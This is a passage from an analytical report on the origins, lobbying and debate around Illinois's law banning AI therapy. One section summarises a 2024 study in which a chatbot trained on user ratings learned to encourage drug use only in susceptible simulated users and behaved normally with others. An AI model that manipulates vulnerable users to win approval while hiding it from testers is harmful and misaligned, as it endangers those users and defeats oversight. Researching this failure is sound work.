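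AB 406 has rules for school counselors that HB 1806 lacks, while HB 1806 requires consent before AI transcribes a session. But the two bills share some distinctive features, including an exemption for self-help materials that do not "purport" to offer professional care. NASW-Nevada says in *AI regulation in Nevada* that its members helped to draft AB 406. NASW-IL probably also brought Morgan more than a general idea, perhaps an outline or a partial draft that he and the Legislative Reference Bureau then developed.

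IDFPR also took some credit in *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), attributing the Act to a "productive collaboration" between itself, legislators and NASW-IL. Hillman thanked the department only for "advising", and neither said when it gave its advice or what changed as a result. The most obvious possible sign of its influence is the penalty clause, which borrows language from existing licensing laws, but that clause was already in the filed bill. Either the department was involved before January 2025 or the drafters copied those laws without its help.

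### The lobbying campaign

NASW-IL did most of the visible lobbying. On its campaign page, it said it had "teamed up with" Morgan and Villivalam to push the bill, and asked members who had written to their legislators earlier in the session to write again. In *NASW-IL Initiative HB 1806 Passes IL Senate Unanimously* (2025), the chapter thanked everyone who had called or emailed. Eight days later, in *IL State Rep. Bob Morgan's Ban on AI Therapists Secures Bipartisan Support*, it asked them to write to the governor.

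The chapter did not say how many people wrote, so it is hard to tell whether the campaign changed any votes.

### Where other groups stood

When Pritzker signed the bill, the NASW Illinois chapter thanked the ACLU of Illinois and the state medical society in *NASW-IL Advocacy At Work* (2025) for their "crucial support" but did not say what either group had done.

The medical society may have supported the bill because a House amendment removed physicians from it, and the ACLU may have done so because an amendment made therapy records confidential. In its July 2025 legislative report, NASW-IL said it was working with the ACLU on client confidentiality in another proposal, an interstate compact for social workers.

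Both connections are guesses. The medical society also supported HB 35, Morgan's insurance bill, so it may have favored limits on AI in health care anyway. The ACLU opposed HB 35, so it evidently judged the two bills separately, but that does not show that the confidentiality clause persuaded it.

NASW-IL did not thank any association of psychologists or counselors, although the law restricts how both professions use AI. The psychologists Marketplace interviewed after the signing had mixed views. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, and said bans like Illinois's fail to address one of the biggest problems, people turning to ChatGPT and companion apps for support. Michelle Kalnasy Powell, who uses AI for billing but not for notes, thought the ban was a good start but might not go far enough.

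Olu Ajilore, a psychiatrist at the University of Illinois Chicago, saw more promise in the technology. He is helping to develop Lumen, an AI voice coach with prepared responses. He said in IPM Newsroom's *New Illinois law looks to put guardrails on AI in mental health* that such tools could help people who are waiting for care.

Technology companies were mostly quiet in public while the bill was before the Illinois legislature, but they may still have influenced it. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* criticizes the Nevada hearings as one-sided and notes that technology trade associations were absent on 7 May. None testified that day, but the minutes show that TechNet, which represents technology companies, had already asked for changes to the definition of AI, and that NASW's lobbyist had accepted them. The changes were partly meant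 to match the definition in other Nevada bills.

The Senate amendment, which Villivalam had filed six days before that hearing, also changed the definition of AI to match the one in another law. TechNet or a similar group could have requested this change, but so could a legislative lawyer who wanted consistent definitions.

### The supporters' case

In committee on 12 March, Morgan said NASW was receiving more and more reports from people who had not realized they were talking to a chatbot during online sessions. Aubrey reported that Morgan also argued that AI cannot exercise ethical judgment, recognize a crisis or respond to a client's nonverbal cues. Morgan later compared AI therapy companies to someone who opens a store on a corner and falsely claims to be a doctor.

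Hillman focused more on accountability. In an interview with The Center Square, a news service, he said that when AI gets something wrong, there is no malpractice insurance and no license to suspend. NASW's *In the Public Eye* (2025) dates the interview to 27 June, after the bill passed but before Pritzker signed it.

These arguments concern chatbots that replace therapists, but NASW also wanted limits on therapists who use AI. Hillman's Nevada testimony best explains why. He described a therapist who entered one sentence about a client discussing their father and got back notes about abuse the client had never mentioned. He also complained that people sign away sensitive data by clicking through terms of use. The Illinois Act addresses both problems: it makes professionals responsible for AI's output and does not count acceptance of broad terms as consent.

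Villivalam again presented the law mainly as a set of standards for professionals. The Act's notice rule applies only to recorded or transcribed sessions, but the Illinois Senate Democrats (2025) claimed in their announcement that therapists must notify patients if they use AI "in any way".

IDFPR's secretary, Mario Treto Jr., said Illinoisans deserved care from qualified professionals, not from programs that draw on "all corners of the internet". The department's release does not quote Governor Pritzker. *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain* (Rinehart, 2025) attributes to him a passage about "protecting the jobs" of behavioral health providers, but those words are IDFPR's. They show how a department in his administration justified the law, but not what he personally thought.

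Morgan and Hillman differed on AI's role in meeting the need for mental health care. In NASW-IL's announcement of the signing, Hillman called it a "dangerous myth" that AI could fill the shortage of mental health providers. Morgan told IPM Newsroom that it was unrealistic to expect licensed professionals alone to meet the need, and that the law was not meant to stop companies from using AI to help treat people. Yet the Act bars companies from offering therapy by AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, no matter how safe the product is.

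### The stories of harm

NASW-IL's campaign page relied on two cases. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters. In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a user to "please die". Both cases were public knowledge before Morgan filed the bill, so they could have influenced it.

The chapter described these cases as failures of AI "in mental health care", but neither product was a therapy service. Hillman himself told the Nevada senators that the Gemini reply went to someone seeking help with homework. The cases are good evidence that chatbots can be dangerous for people in distress, and a therapy product built on similar technology could fail in similar ways. They support HB 1806 less strongly, because the law might not have applied to either product.

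The best-known story came later, in August, when IDFPR cited a Washington Post report, *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025), about a therapy chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. The chatbot came from an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

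The researchers tested what happens when developers train a chatbot to please its users. They began with a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 that gave almost no harmful advice in therapy conversations. Another AI model played the users and rated the replies. Some of these simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged them. The researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on the ratings, and within a few rounds it was encouraging these users. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, it learned to pick them out and behaved normally with everyone else.

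The experiment therefore shows how a common commercial incentive could make a chatbot dangerous in ways that ordinary testing might miss. It does not show that any therapy product on sale in Illinois gave such advice. NASW-IL did not make this distinction when Pritzker signed the bill. It said a chatbot had told a journalist that using methamphetamine before driving a cab was acceptable, which appears to be a garbled version of the same story.

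The study came out in November 2024, so legislators could have read it before they voted. The Post published its article on 31 May 2025, the day after the House's final vote. On 6 June, Miller (2025) connected the article to HB 1806 in *AI 'therapy' will soon be outlawed here*, on Capitol Fax, a site about Illinois politics. The article may have influenced how Pritzker's administration presented the law, but it cannot explain why the legislature passed it.

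Morgan told Marketplace a similar story he had heard from a therapist, about a chatbot that encouraged a person with an addiction to take more drugs. Marketplace did not name the product or say when the incident happened. The story could have been a real case or another retelling of the experiment.

### Objections and replies

The most direct objection before the signing came from Neil Parikh, a cofounder of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. He told The Center Square that about 1,500 people in Illinois would lose access to the company's tool, and that some people cannot afford a therapist or have to drive two hours to see one. He also complained that the bill did nothing to work out how to design safe systems. Hillman replied that filling the gap with unregulated bots was a gamble with people's lives, and that the bill already had guardrails.

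By "guardrails", Parikh meant safety standards that an AI therapist could meet, while Hillman meant limits that kept AI out of the therapist's role. Hillman had a good point about accountability, but he did not say where Parikh's users should go instead. Parikh had a commercial interest in the outcome, and he raised his objection after both chambers had passed the bill.

Some evidence suggested that AI therapy could work. The Reason Foundation cites a randomized trial at Dartmouth in which people who used a therapy chatbot reported significantly fewer symptoms. One trial does not show that AI therapy products in general are safe, but it supports allowing those that pass such tests.

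Nevada Sen. Angela Taylor, who chaired the 7 May hearing, worried that AI might improve long before her state's legislature met again in two years. A representative of Nevada's school boards suggested an exception for products that a federal agency or national association had judged safe. According to the Reason Foundation, the bill's sponsor did not welcome the idea and the committee dropped it. The Illinois Act has no such exception either, but the Illinois legislature meets every year and could add one sooner.

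Two weeks after the signing, Rinehart objected mainly that the law's boundaries were vague. He asked how it would apply to meditation apps, mood journals and ChatGPT, which many people use for emotional support although OpenAI does not market it as therapy. NASW-IL had already answered part of this, saying that apps with only general content, such as meditations or mood trackers, were exempt, but that chatbots that offered advice or emotional support in a therapeutic manner were not.

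Morgan gave a narrower answer, telling IPM Newsroom that the law was aimed at businesses starting therapy chatbots, not at people who turn to ChatGPT. NASW-IL's reading could cover ChatGPT because it can offer much the same emotional support as a therapy bot, but Morgan's account suggests that its maker was not a target.

Rinehart preferred the approach of Utah's HB 452, which requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, restricts their advertising and protects users' data, but does not ban them. Disclosure would have addressed Morgan's complaint about people who didn't know they were talking to a machine, but not his other argument, that AI can't recognize a crisis, because users face that danger even if they know they are using AI.

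Rinehart also saw the law as partly economic protectionism. NASW-IL's members do benefit when the state bars their competitors, and the chapter was open about its interest in the profession. It warned on its campaign page that without the bill "the integrity of our profession will be at risk", and Hillman told the Nevada senators that "we are also protecting licensed professionals". NASW-IL answered that the issue was client safety, and that licensing exists because therapists need training, ethics and supervision to do their work safely.

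That answer is plausible, but the conflict of interest remains. In the chapter's favor, the bill also placed new duties on chapter members, including the consent rule. But the ban on unlicensed human therapists protects those members from competition that has nothing to do with AI.

In *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, published by the University of Illinois's public affairs institute (IGPA), Gerke, a legal scholar, called the ban a meaningful step but questioned whether a maximum fine of $10,000 would deter companies. The fine applies to each violation, so the total could be much higher if IDFPR counted every user or session separately. Rinehart thought *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case then before the US Supreme Court about limits on what counselors may say to clients, could show companies how to challenge the ban on free speech grounds.

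### Whether Illinois was first

NASW-IL said on 22 May that Illinois was "the first state to pass laws around AI protection", but the bill was not yet law and other states had already passed laws on AI. On 30 May the chapter said more cautiously that Illinois was "poised to become" the first state to regulate AI tools in mental health care, but Utah had already enacted HB 452 that spring.

Illinois was not the first state to ban AI therapists. It introduced its bill before Nevada did, but Nevada's law came eight weeks earlier. Nevada's governor signed AB 406 on 5 June and it took effect on 1 July, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). Both states ban AI therapists, but Nevada's ban covers systems "specifically programmed" to provide therapy, while Illinois regulates therapy regardless of who or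 what provides it.

Hillman, who had worked on both bills, changed his wording and by 27 June was calling Illinois "one of the first states alongside Nevada". NASW-IL's announcement of the signing also said "one of the first". Some of the press still said Illinois was the first, including the Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy* (2025), published a week after Pritzker signed the bill. *State lawmakers on the push to ban AI therapy in Illinois*, from the public radio program The 21st Show, was more accurate. It described Illinois as reportedly the third state with this kind of law, after Utah and Nevada, although Utah's law sets disclosure rules rather than a ban.
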